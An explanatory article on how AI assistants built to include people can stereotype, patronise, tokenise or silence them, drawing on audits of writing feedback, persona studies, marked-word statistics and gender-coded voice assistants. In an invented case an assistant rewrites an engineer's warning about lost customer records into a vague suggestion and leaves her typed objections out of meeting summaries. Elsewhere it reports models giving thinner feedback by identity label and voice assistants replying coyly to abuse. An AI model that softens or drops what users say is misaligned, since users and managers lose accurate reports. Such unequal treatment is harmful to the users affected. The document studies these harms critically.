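# How AI assistants meant to include people can stereotype, patronise or silence them

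## What these assistants do and what counts as harm despite good intent

An inclusion assistant is an AI system that moderates, mentors, rewrites, summarises or facilitates, and whose makers intend it at least partly to help people take part in something such as a discussion, a course or a job. Most of these systems now run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Few are called inclusion assistants. For example, a school may buy a feedback tool mainly to save teachers' time and partly in the hope that quieter pupils will get more attention.

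These assistants fall into three broad kinds. Moderators police and guide group discussion. For example, a system on a neighbourhood forum might hide an insult and then ask a member who has gone quiet what she thinks. Mentors and feedback tools comment on one person's work, as when a pupil submits a draft essay and gets remarks in the margin seconds later. Communication assistants relay or change what people say to each other. The most familiar example is automatic captioning on video calls.

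### Why people build them

Human help of this sort is scarce. On the discussion site Reddit, volunteers do much of the moderation. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among them, cites an estimate that their unpaid work is worth at least $3.4 million a year, and notes that many burn out and leave. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) traces the burnout to the volume of posts, poor tools and abuse from users who resent the moderators' decisions. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) points out that expert facilitators, who steer a discussion as well as policing it, cost too much to use at scale.

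In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years AI systems would take on more of the content enforcement on its apps and reduce its reliance on outside contractors, while people would still handle decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts. One reason Meta gave was that the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by November Meta employees were telling the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that on average the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Both accounts could be true, since the average can improve while results get worse for speakers of a small language.

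*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) describes US school districts piloting feedback tools such as MagicSchool and Khanmigo, which appeal to overburdened teachers. Research mentors are also in short supply, and *METIS* (Kumar, Trehan and Chopra, 2026) introduces an assistant that takes undergraduates without one from an idea to a paper. Language models acting as judges rated its answers higher than GPT-5's on 54% of 90 test prompts. The margin is thin, and these ratings do not show that students learned anything.

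The other reason for building these systems is that speaking up is risky. Online harassment falls disproportionately on women and historically marginalised groups, and Goldberg and colleagues note that some of them stay out of public discussion as a result, so removing abuse is a way of including people. Subtler forms of the problem occur in offices. *Beyond a Neutral Tool or Teammate* (Duan, Freeman and McNeese, 2026) reviews research in which men interrupt women more often and more successfully, groups ignore or override women's contributions, and women who assert themselves are penalised in evaluations and promotions. Duan and colleagues, who interviewed AI professionals about possible remedies, see some promise in software that gives feedback at "low interpersonal risk". For example, a person can ask it, instead of a colleague, whether a message sounds too blunt.

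People in this position often lack psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up in a group without punishment or humiliation. Because it is a belief, researchers measure it by asking people. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used seven-point scales to measure how far participants felt heard, supported and free to disagree. Counting messages or words would be a poor substitute, because in this experiment a design intended to protect junior members seemed to make them type more but clearly left them feeling less safe.

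### Two meanings of "minority"

A demographic minority is a group that is small or disadvantaged in a setting because of a trait such as race, gender, disability or first language. A dissenting minority is any group whose opinion is outnumbered, whatever its members' traits. Lee and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean only the dissenting kind, and they assigned the role of lone junior at random. Duan and colleagues write about women in mostly male teams. These women are a demographic minority but may agree with their colleagues about everything.

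It is usually unsafe to apply findings about people who hold a minority opinion to people who belong to a minority group, or the reverse. Someone assigned to dissent in an experiment can stop when the session ends, and nobody in the room arrived with beliefs about "people like that". The remedies also differ. Anonymity can in principle protect a person with an unpopular view, but it does little for an engineer whose sign-language interpreter is on everybody's screen. An assistant could stop all interruptions of women in a meeting without making the group more willing to consider an argument it dislikes. Many people are in both minorities, and it may be hard even for them to tell whether the group is discounting the argument or the person.

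### Representational and allocative harm

Researchers who study fairness in AI distinguish allocative harm from representational harm. Allocative harm (many papers write "allocational") occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of some group of opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or housing. Representational harm concerns how a system depicts or addresses them. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits the distinction to Barocas and colleagues in 2017, and gives an example of representational harm in which image searches for "doctor" returned more men than women.

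One system can cause both representational and allocative harm. In an example from *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025), biased associations in a language model make women less visible as leaders, a representational harm, and contribute to unfair hiring, an allocative one. The same paper adds a third effect, that people come to imagine fewer futures for themselves. According to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), representational harm is often a cause of allocative harm but can also do damage on its own.

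The 2023 paper also held that image and language systems do not typically allocate anything and are therefore less prone to allocative harm. That assumption fits inclusion assistants less well. A moderation system controls whose posts other people see. Critical comments on an essay are also a resource, because a pupil who gets fewer of them has less to revise with. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found in experiments that details about a user's identity, when irrelevant to the task, lowered the accuracy, usefulness, completeness and safety of models' answers. The affected users see no insult and have no second answer to compare with theirs, so they may not notice the poorer service.

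Good intent does not settle whether either kind of harm has occurred, as research on human teachers illustrates. Tan and colleagues summarise studies in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraise the work of minority students and avoid substantive criticism for fear of appearing racist. The teachers mean well, but the students still go without the criticism. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical basis for this. Speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language, separates what a speaker does in saying something (praising, warning, classifying) from the effect on the world. The paper treats representational harm as one of these effects. On that view, a designer's kindness may bear on how much to blame the designer, and perhaps on how quickly the harm is repaired, but not on whether the harm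 occurred. The recipient's annoyance does not prove harm either, since fair criticism also annoys people.

### Four harms in one team

An invented case helps distinguish the four harms. Mara is a database engineer and the only deaf member of a team of eight. Her company has installed an assistant that captions meetings, comments on design documents, keeps the agenda and writes summaries. It has access to staff profiles, including a note in hers that she is deaf and uses captions. She is also alone in opposing a launch date, because she thinks the move to a new database will lose customer records.

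*Stereotype reinforcement* is output that treats a person according to a generalisation about their group, or that makes more people believe the generalisation. When the manager asks for a web page introducing the team, the assistant describes Mara's colleagues by what they have built but calls her an inspiring example of resilience. The phrase is flattering, but readers learn nothing about her databases. She may well be resilient, but the assistant's only evidence for it is that she is deaf.

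A week later she submits a design document. The assistant praises its clarity and explains what a database index is, but when a colleague submits a document of the same quality, it asks hard questions about recovery after a crash. This is *patronising help*, which is unrequested help that assumes a person is less capable than the evidence about them shows. Switching on captions for Mara without asking her that morning would not be patronising, since her profile records that she uses them and using captions has no bearing on her engineering. An assistant that intervenes readily has more occasions to patronise, and there is some sign that current designs intervene readily. Tsirmpas and colleagues gave short excerpts of discussions to six open models and a panel of human experts, and the models chose to intervene more often and relied more on praise. The experts were computational social scientists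 and may not be working facilitators, so their restraint is an imperfect standard.

*Tokenistic support* makes a minority visible or represented without giving its members influence. Suppose the assistant adds a standing agenda item called "accessibility perspective", gives Mara the first turn and highlights her remarks in colour. She uses the turn to warn about the lost records, and her warning appears accurately in the summary. But the manager had fixed the launch date the day before. The support is tokenistic because nothing she said could have changed the result. Losing the argument would not be enough to make it tokenistic, since people can have influence without getting their way.

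*Silencing* covers removing, altering or discounting what people say, and also leading them to decide not to say it. Mara types some of her objections into the chat, but the assistant summarises only the audio, so the summary leaves them out. On another day its rewriting function turns "this will lose customer records" into a suggestion to revisit data handling at some point. Goldberg and colleagues see a related risk that tools prompting people to reword a post before publishing will favour the styles of language that models handle best, and so disadvantage underrepresented groups. After a month Mara stops raising the matter, which is also silencing, although a log of deleted messages would not show it.

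The harms overlap in practice, and fixing one can cause another. If the company deleted the line about deafness from Mara's profile, the talk of resilience would probably stop, but she might also lose the captions.

### How a model responds to identity, and how to test for it

Nobody told the assistant to take Mara's deafness into account when it read her design document. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, calculating at each step what is likely to come next given all the text in its input. That text can include a profile line, a first name, earlier messages or the user's dialect. In the model's training text, details like these correlate with differences in what people say to and about one another, so changing a detail changes how likely each next word is.

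In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found that small cues about a user's identity changed the answers of the models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, across 14.8 million prompts about health, pay and the law. One of their questions was whether two days of unexplained weight loss called for a doctor. They asked it without any cue, with a note that the user's name was Tyrone, with a note that the user was a Black man, in African American English, and after earlier conversation from a Black user. In the experiments of *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), stated traits tended to have more effect than hints.

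A user's wording can change a model's advice even if the model doesn't identify who the user is. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the open model OLMo-2 to guess the race of people writing in African American English, it never answered "Black", yet dialect produced larger disparities in its advice than in that of the other two models.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in five small open models. They wrote pairs of conversations that matched except for hints about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and ended each with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black, or a child, shifted the recommendations in all five models, but hints that the user was White shifted them in none, perhaps because the models treat a White user as the default. The models' internal activity also differed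 between paired conversations, and where it differed more, the films tended to differ more too. Telling a model to ignore demographics sometimes made the stereotyping worse. Film recommendations are low stakes, but Yan and colleagues' complaint that the user cannot see the adjustment, contest it or opt out applies to any assistant.

The standard way to detect such harm from outside is a counterfactual audit, in which a tester gives a system the same input several times, changes only the stated identity, and compares the outputs. Tan and colleagues used this method to study writing feedback. They had four language models, all now old, each comment on 600 essays by eighth-grade pupils under a fixed instruction to act as an English teacher. Then they repeated the request with one sentence added, for example that the student was Black, or White, or had a learning disability, and counted which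 words became more common under each label. Feedback for students labelled by race, language or disability often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. They needed many essays because these models vary their wording from run to run, so a single pair of outputs proves little. The lists of distinctive words stabilised only after about 300 essays.

An audit of this kind shows that groups are treated differently, but it takes a further argument to show that the difference is harmful. Tonneau and colleagues chose questions to which race and gender are irrelevant, so they can call any gap between groups bias. Bias is harder to judge when a pupil is still learning English, because a good teacher might well write different comments for that pupil.

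The choice of cue matters as well. Names alone produced smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels in Tan and colleagues' study, so an audit using only names could have missed most of the problem. Tonneau and colleagues found that in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, an audit relying on one type of cue would contradict the majority of the other cues about which group fares better. To check its feedback tool, Mara's company would have to submit her design document with and without the profile line, and then perhaps again in the written English of someone whose first language is a sign language.

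## Stereotypes in an assistant's words and in its own persona

The assistant in Mara's company used the note about her deafness twice. It adapted to something relevant when it switched on captions for her, but it reinforced a stereotype when it wrote the line about resilience on the team page. An assistant can treat somebody as a type without spreading a belief about the group, and vice versa. If it privately complimented Mara on her resilience, it would treat her as a type without persuading anyone else. A maths exercise about an invented girl called Maria who cannot do fractions mistreats no actual person, but pupils who meet fifty such exercises may conclude that girls called Maria are bad at fractions.

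An adjustment is more likely to be adaptation than stereotype if it serves the task and if something about the person, beyond membership of the group, shows that it suits them. Captions meet both conditions, while the talk of resilience meets neither. It is harder to judge an assistant that adds Spanish words to a profile it drafts for a user named Garcia. Some users would be pleased, but a surname is poor evidence of how somebody wants to sound, and the assistant could ask.

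Treating everybody identically doesn't avoid the problem. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of companion chatbots with a racial identity, uses a distinction between invariance, where a system behaves the same way towards every group, and adaptation, where its behaviour varies. An invariant assistant tends to end up with the majority's habits, such as Standard American English. An adaptive one with only a label to go on must assume that people with that label behave in some particular way. The paper cites an experiment in which speakers of African American English preferred a model that wrote Standard American English to one that imitated their dialect. Some participants called the imitation a mockery.

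### Why a compliment can do harm

A positive stereotype is a flattering generalisation about a group, for example that its members are resilient or warm. It still treats a person as a member of the group rather than as an individual. Critics also argue that positive stereotypes narrow what people expect of the group and hide the disadvantages it faces. Flattering generalisations may not all have every one of these effects, and some of these claims have better evidence than others.

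The claim that a compliment can replace the individual has some support from people who know someone with Down syndrome. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten caregivers and professionals to try Persona-L, a system that generates chatbot personas of people with Down syndrome. One participant complained that most people know only that "somebody's happy" and likes to hug. Others found the personas uniformly pleasant, with no bad days or struggles. A compliment displaces less of the person when the reader also learns other things about them. A team page that described Mara's databases and then called her resilient would displace less than one that mentioned only her resilience.

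Flattering stereotypes can narrow expectations because people use stereotypes to judge how members of a group ought to be, as well as to describe them. Someone from a supposedly cheerful group who complains is then also breaking a rule about how they should behave. This is plausible, but the interviews do not test it. The caregivers recognised the cheerful image, but none was asked for evidence that a particular person had suffered for failing to live up to it.

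*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) uses the term toxic positivity for upbeat language that denies or plays down people's experience of marginalisation. Calling Mara resilient praises her for coping but leaves out what she had to cope with. A reader who admires her has no particular reason to ask whether last month's meetings had captions. Analysing the words can show that hardship is missing, but not that anyone was misled.

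One could object that flattering portrayals counteract demeaning ones. Older language models gave more negative or toxic scores to sentences that mentioned disability, while research that Bombieri and colleagues review found that newer models write about it more positively, which is surely an improvement. Caregivers in the Persona-L interviews also found the words "persistent" and "creative" true and empowering, and Bombieri and colleagues accept that one disabled person may enjoy being a model of resilience while another finds it disrespectful.

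The objection works only if the flattering belief replaces the demeaning one, and it often doesn't. Research that Wu and colleagues cite found that many people see children with Down syndrome as pleasant and cooperative, yet hesitation about having them in ordinary classrooms persists. People can believe that someone is both warm and incompetent. An account of Mara's databases would be the best answer to the idea that deaf people cannot be engineers.

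Correcting an over-flattering portrayal of a group risks understating what its members can do. One caregiver thought "Customer Service Professional" was an unrealistic job for most people with Down syndrome and suggested a part-time role at a community centre. That suggestion may be realistic, or it may reflect low expectations from someone close to the group. Nobody with Down syndrome took part in the interviews, so their view of it is unknown.

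### Counting marked words

Linguists call a category marked when speakers name it and unmarked when they take it for granted, as when a woman is called "a woman engineer" and a man just "an engineer". In 2023 Myra Cheng, Esin Durmus and Dan Jurafsky based a measurement called Marked Personas on this idea. A researcher has a model describe many people from a marked group, such as Black women, and many from a reference group, usually White people or men. The researcher then looks for words that are unusually common in the descriptions of the marked group.

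Dividing one frequency by the other works badly, because a word that occurs three times in one set of texts and never in the other gives an infinite ratio. The method therefore compares the logarithms of the odds, after some smoothing:

δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

z = δ / √[1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)]

Here y₁ is how often the word occurs in the first set of texts and n₁ is the total number of words in that set, while y₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for the second set. The researcher adds an imaginary count, a, for the word to both sets, and A is the sum of the imaginary counts for all words. Statisticians call this smoothing a Dirichlet prior. Common words usually get a larger a, so that the calculation starts by assuming both sets use each word at its ordinary rate. The log-odds ratio δ measures how much higher the word's odds are in the first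 set than in the second. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives z, which also takes into account how many occurrences the difference is based on.

Suppose each set has 10,000 words, and "resilience" occurs 30 times in descriptions of Black women and 6 times in descriptions of White women. If a is 2 and A is 1,000, the odds are 32/10,968 in the first set and 8/10,992 in the second, so δ is about 1.39. The standard error is √(1/32 + 1/8), or about 0.40, and z is about 3.5. Suppose also that "tapestry" occurs three times in the first set and never in the second, and has an a of 0.2 because it is rare. Its δ is larger, about 2.77, but its standard error is about 2.30, so its z is only 1.2. Researchers commonly use a cut-off of 1.96, so "resilience" counts as a marked word and "tapestry" does not.

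Even if the two sets did not differ, about one word in forty would pass that cut-off by chance, producing dozens of false alarms in a vocabulary of several thousand. The formula also treats every occurrence as independent, although a single essay may repeat a word ten times. A marked word need not be a stereotype, so people still have to read the list and debate which words are.

### Resilience, heritage and the star pupil

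Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, applied the method to five open models. A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person. The researchers reviewed 47 papers and identified nine common ways of writing such prompts, which combine three formats with three ways of signalling identity. The format may be a direct instruction ("You are..."), a third-person one ("Think of...") or a short interview in which the persona states its identity. The signal may be a description such as "a Hispanic woman", a form-style entry, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". They tried every combination on fifteen groups defined by race and gender, asked for self-descriptions and social media bios, and collected 100 responses to each prompt.

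"Resilience" and "strength" were among the most frequent marked words for Black women and Black men. Words such as "heritage" and "culture" recurred for groups other than White people, so those personas were mainly about their own ethnicity. Asian women were described as "petite" and "delicate", and Middle Eastern men were described with words such as "faith" and "hospitality". The words for White men included "outdoor", "computer", "beer" and "honesty", which also form a cliché, but one about hobbies and character rather than ethnicity. This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that hints that a user was White did not change film recommendations.

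The models also sometimes switched language for Hispanic personas, although every prompt was in English. When told to think of a Hispanic person, one model wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in another language. This hardly ever happened for other groups.

Signalling identity by name, or using the interview format, produced the fewest marked words in all five models. Names may have this effect because the model often fails to recognise the group. Some surnames common among Black Americans produced personas living in France, and Tan and colleagues found that names had weaker effects than labels on essay feedback. But the interview format reduces stereotyping even when it states race and gender outright, so missed identities cannot fully explain the results. In the best-performing model, the interview format also brought simulated answers to opinion surveys somewhat closer to those of real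 members of the groups. This suggests that a model can be told a person's group without making it the theme of everything it writes.

Lutz and colleagues tested five models by having them speak as members of a group. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, was among the worst for stereotyping, and a much smaller one was the best. All five are now old, so the ranking matters less than the finding that larger models don't automatically stereotype less. Speaking as a member of a group is close to what an assistant does when it drafts a user's bio, but further from what a tutor or a moderator does.

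Bombieri and colleagues compared 1,080 generated social media posts with 1,250 first-person posts from six disability forums on Reddit. To generate the posts, they prompted three old models to imagine being a person with a disability, or specifically with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression, and to introduce themselves. Between 96% and nearly 100% of the generated posts had a positive tone, depending on the model, whereas 53% of the Reddit posts had a negative one. GPT-4o-mini's posts showed no signs of depression even when the prompt specified a depressed person, while a classifier found moderate or severe signs in about 47% of the Reddit posts. The words "community", "journey" and "grateful" were distinctive of the generated posts, and "job", "pain", "money" and "doctor" of the Reddit posts.

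These figures exaggerate how far the models idealise disability in particular. One of the forums was for depression, and people may be more likely to post on such forums when something has gone wrong. More importantly, the same models were just as cheerful when the prompt mentioned only "a person", so much of the gap comes from how they write introductions for anybody.

The comparison between the two kinds of generated post is more informative. Posts written as disabled people used "inclusion", "proud" and "strength" more often, and tended to move from challenge through growth to acceptance. Posts written as generic people mostly described a nice day, with hikes, pasta and sunsets. Bombieri and colleagues also say that the models associated work with non-disabled people, but the evidence is weak. "Career" only just passes the cut-off, and "status", one of the strongest words in their work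 category, appeared in their prompt for generic people.

Their results also bear on whether flattery drives out negative beliefs. The words distinctive of the disability posts had more negative emotional associations (39%) than those distinctive of the generic posts (21%). Some of these words, such as "depression", echo the prompts. But "struggle" and "isolation" also appeared alongside "victory", perhaps because a victory implies hardship. No disabled people rated the posts, so it is unknown which ones disabled readers would object to.

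Names alone can produce a stereotype. In Stanford HAI's *How Harmful Are AI’s Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024), the researcher Faye-Marie Vassel describes asking models for stories about a star pupil and a struggling one. The struggling pupil's name overwhelmingly suggested a marginalised race and gender, in some contexts by a factor of a thousand. Maria was almost never the star, and when she was, her subject was not science or mathematics. Sarah, whose name suggests a White girl, excelled at everything and rescued Jamal and Carlos. Native Americans rarely appeared as learners, though other pupils sometimes studied their history.

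Priya, by contrast, was often the star. This is the "model minority" stereotype that Asian pupils are all naturally good at science. Such a flattering expectation might do harm, because a real Priya who is stuck on an equation may be less inclined to admit it, and a teacher who shares the expectation may be slower to notice.

The prompts required a struggling pupil, so the bias lies in who the models chose for that role. Any single story would be harmless, since some Marias do struggle, and a teacher who generated one worksheet could not spot the pattern. The stories also cannot show whether a tutoring system expects less of a real pupil called Maria. The models were early ones, and newer models may assign the roles differently.

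### The double bind of a female-coded assistant

An assistant with a voice or a name has a persona of its own, and people react to it socially. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that people treat computers much as they treat one another. In their account, which researchers call "computers are social actors", people learn habits such as politeness from other people and apply them to any machine that responds in a sufficiently human way, even when they know it is a machine.

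People carry their social habits over to chatbots only in part. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) reviews a study of conversations with an early chatbot, Jabberwacky, in which insults were far more frequent and aggressive than in conversations between people. The researchers concluded that users knew their words were harmless and treated the program as something between an object and a human.

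If people apply social rules to assistants, they may apply gendered ones. In 2017 journalists found that Siri, Alexa and other assistants, most of them with female voices, gave coy or submissive replies to insults and sexual demands. One of Siri's replies, "I'd blush if I could", became the title of a UNESCO report. A gentle assistant that comes across as female confirms the stereotype that women are accommodating. But people might penalise an assertive assistant with a woman's voice, since Duan and colleagues' review found that they penalise women who assert themselves.

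Companies have tried making assistants more assertive. In 2022 the beauty brand Lux released an add-on that made voice assistants answer insults with insults, and in 2024 Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released one that explained to abusive users why their remarks were sexist. Lima and Morisseau expect such replies to backfire by provoking reactance, the urge to resist perceived attempts to control one's behaviour. They cite a study of 1,486 Chinese students in which both men and women found overtly positive portrayals of gender patronising, but that study was not about assistants that answer back. They also cite contrary evidence from an experiment in which a robot that behaved in a feminist manner gained credibility with girls and reduced gender bias in boys. Backlash is therefore a reasonable prediction with mixed support, whereas there are documented cases of problems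 with gentle replies, the other side of the double bind.

Lima and Morisseau suggest that designers use calmer replies, such as "This could be misinterpreted", which neither flirt nor accuse. Designers can also make the assistant's gender less prominent, as Apple did in 2021 when it stopped giving Siri a female voice by default. However, a neutral-sounding voice may not remove gender, because users tend to sort voices into male and female.

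### A woman's voice in a team of men

The same social habits might be useful. If a lone woman in a team of men benefits when a second woman joins, she might also benefit a little from a female-sounding assistant. Hwang and Won (2024), in *The Sound of Support*, tested this with 178 people in 60 online teams of three. Half the teams had only one woman and half had only one man. Each team spent ten minutes thinking of ways to save water or energy and fifteen minutes deciding which of five employees to promote, with a female-voiced agent for one task and a male-voiced agent for the other. The agent read out the instructions, kept time and offered an idea or an argument after every three human turns. A researcher played the agent's lines from recordings, so its script did not depend on its voice.

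On average, the agent's voice made no difference to anything Hwang and Won measured. Effects appeared only when they separated women from men and lone members from the rest. Lone women liked the agent more than other participants did, especially when it had a female voice. With that voice, they also produced more ideas than even the women in mostly female teams. Lone men liked the agent less than other men did and had no preference between voices, but they produced the most ideas when the agent did not sound male. The voice had no detectable effect on how often teams agreed about promotions.

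The paper's findings on how much people talked are less clear, and it is safest to draw no conclusion from them. According to the abstract, lone men talked more with a male voice, but in the detailed results they talked most with a female one. The abstract also reports that lone women talked more with a female voice, while the detailed results show little difference.

The finding about ideas is also fragile. Each lone woman did the brainstorming task only once, so about fifteen did it with each voice, and Hwang and Won warn that small effects may not replicate outside the laboratory. Women who reported more past marginalisation did not seem to benefit, which would mean the voice helps least the women who most need support. But that result fell short of the usual threshold for significance, and few participants reported severe marginalisation.

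The experiment did not measure whether the assistant's female voice reinforced a stereotype. People already associate reading out instructions and keeping time with women, so even if the voice helps the lone woman come up with more ideas, it may also make the two men slightly more convinced that women are suited to assisting. A repeat of the study could check this with a short questionnaire for the men.

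### Companions with a race

Meta gave some of its AI profiles racial identities in 2023. One, called Liv, introduced itself as a "proud Black queer momma of two" and wrote about Kwanzaa, collard greens and fried chicken. When the profiles drew wide attention in 2025, critics called Liv a caricature, and Meta shut the profiles down.

Wang and colleagues examined how a persona's race affects the answers of three more recent models when the prompt doesn't ask for cultural detail. They told each model only the persona's race, gender, age and income, and had it fill in two questionnaires that psychologists use with people, one on aggression (scored from 29 to 145) and one on submissive behaviour (16 to 80). They ran each questionnaire three times for each of 300 personas. The table gives the estimated difference in points between male personas of each race and otherwise identical White male personas.

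| Male persona and scale | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, submissiveness | +5.9 | +11.8 | +5.0 |
| Asian, aggression | −10.3 | +9.2 | no reliable difference |
| Black, aggression | no reliable difference | +21.3 | +7.7 |
| Hispanic, aggression | no reliable difference | +24.6 | +9.5 |
| Indigenous, aggression | no reliable difference | +32.5 | +10.3 |

Only the submissive Asian persona appears in all three models. The large aggression gaps in Ministral come mostly from its White personas, which averaged about 76, compared with roughly 95 in the other two models. Scores for Black, Hispanic and Indigenous personas were similar in all three models. In GPT-5-nano, race had almost no effect on aggression, but low-income personas scored about 13 points higher than middle-income ones, and women scored about 12 points lower than men. Wang and colleagues suspect,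 without direct evidence, that GPT-5-nano's developer targeted racial stereotypes specifically, which would explain the pattern. Questionnaire scores are also only indirect evidence of behaviour in conversation, and the audit includes no human scores for comparison.

Wang and colleagues interviewed twelve people in the United States who use AI companions. Participants chose a race and gender for a chatbot, then tried two versions of it. One was instructed to bring up its race naturally, and the other to have no race. The first made remarks such as "Growing up as an Asian woman, I've learned to balance gratitude with boundaries", which one participant called forced. Nearly everyone preferred the version without a race, and some thought it was better at playing the race they had chosen, though they were apparently imagining that race themselves.

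Yet several participants wanted some stereotyping, or something hard to distinguish from it. One, who was Asian, said that after a bad day he would like comfort from an Asian father figure. Another objected when a Black companion seemed too meek, because in his view Black people always defend themselves. A third pointed out that without any stereotypes, personas become hard to tell apart. Twelve interviews cannot show how common these wishes are, but they do show that user satisfaction is a poor test of a persona. A user can be satisfied because the companion confirms a belief about other people, and this may harm people who never use the companion.

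### Does abuse of assistants carry over to people?

A common worry about female-coded assistants is that men who get used to insulting Alexa will treat women worse. Lima and Morisseau argue that there is little evidence for this. Companies do not publish users' conversations, so nobody outside them knows how common the insults are. Researchers mostly write the abusive messages themselves and record the replies. Some insults from real users are probably play or a way to release frustration. Lima and Morisseau also compare the worry to earlier fears about violent video games, which later research has largely reassessed. In one study, people who abused robots were also more abusive in their ordinary tweets, which looks more like a stable trait of some users than a habit they picked up from machines.

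Their argument shows that carry-over is unproven, but doesn't rule it out. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that dealings with AI may affect later dealings with people, though it concedes that the findings are limited and sometimes indirect. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025) suggests a mechanism: someone who spends a lot of time with a partner that never objects may find it harder to negotiate with people who do. It also cites a survey linking hostile sexism to interest in sex with robots, but the sexist attitudes could easily have come first.

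Lima and Morisseau do accept that insulting an assistant can do harm when other people are listening. If a teenager insults the kitchen speaker and the family laughs, everyone in the room picks up the idea that such insults are acceptable, whether or not the device counts as a woman. They cite research in which sexist jokes made men who were already hostile to women more willing to defend the status quo between the sexes. A coy reply from the assistant adds to the harm, because a developer chose it and it makes submitting to abuse seem normal.

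A stock answer that has a female-voiced assistant flirt with someone who insults it is a demeaning portrayal of women, whatever the user does next. This is a reason to change such replies even if they don't affect how users treat other people. The case for having assistants lecture their users is weaker, because it rests largely on the hope that lectures will change how users treat others. Testing whether they do would require experiments that follow users over time and conversation records that only the companies hold.

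## Feedback and answers that patronise

Patronising treatment is polite and often consists of leaving something out, so it is harder to spot than a coy reply to an insult, which anyone can read and object to.

Researchers who build filters for online abuse call language patronising and condescending when it takes a superior attitude towards vulnerable people or presents them as objects of pity. *PclGPT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a writer who admires poor children for striving "despite their humble beginnings". Such writers often mean well and do not notice the condescension. Software tends to miss it too. Patronising texts scored far lower than hate speech on a widely used toxicity scale. When asked to identify patronising text in English news paragraphs, GPT-4 scored 54 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A much smaller model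 trained on labelled examples scored 77.

An answer can also patronise without using condescending words. Mara received an explanation of a database index that would have suited a trainee. It was patronising because the document she had just submitted made clear that she is a database engineer.

Patronising help is by definition unrequested and underestimates the person. When an assistant meant to include people patronises someone, it typically underestimates them because of a group they belong to, and typically leaves them worse off, for example by omitting content or making them spend time asking again. Help can be patronising without meeting these last two conditions. A man who explains email to everybody is patronising without discriminating, and a needless definition that takes a second to skip barely affects the reader. Cases that meet all four conditions are the most worth preventing,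 and the conditions help when people's intuitions about a case differ.

### Screen readers, short sentences and nerves

Suppose a blind engineer mentions her screen reader, asks for a derivation, and gets every step, but with the formulas spelled out in words instead of the usual notation. She did not ask for this, and the assistant did it only because she is blind. The format may be a clumsy choice, since screen readers can handle properly marked-up equations and a long formula in words is tedious to listen to. But it is not patronising, because the assistant has assumed nothing about her ability to follow the mathematics. It would be patronising if the assistant had also left out the derivation.

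A dyslexic reader who asks for short sentences has no complaint when he gets them, however simple they are. But he did not ask for fewer ideas, and he may have wanted short sentences only for the rental contract he was reading. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve disabled adults in the United States and found that they mostly told assistants what they needed for a particular task, rather than naming a diagnosis. Assistants with a memory can carry such an instruction into later tasks where it does not belong, and so give help that the user did not request. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user.

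Extra praise for a nervous beginner is the least clear of these cases. If she has said that she is nervous, the assistant is responding to her and not to a group. Whether the praise harms her depends on what other feedback it replaces. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) summarises a popular model by the education researchers John Hattie and Helen Timperley, in which feedback can address the task, the process of doing it, the learner's control over her own work, or the learner as a person. Praise usually addresses the learner as a person, while effective feedback moves through the other three levels.

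There is also a case for the praise. Hattie argues in later work that students use feedback only when the likely gain seems worth the effort, time and emotional risk. A beginner who closes the window in dismay learns nothing from the criticism. Adding praise to the criticism therefore seems harmless and may help. But the assistant patronises her if it offers only praise because it treats her as too fragile or too limited to improve.

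### The same essay under different labels

Tan and colleagues' audit of writing feedback is the most detailed evidence on whether assistants make this replacement. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B gave feedback on 600 essays. Half argued for or against compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers compared feedback for students labelled Black, Hispanic or Asian with feedback for students labelled White, and made similar comparisons for gender, motivation and achievement. For English learners and students with a learning disability, the baseline was feedback given without a label.

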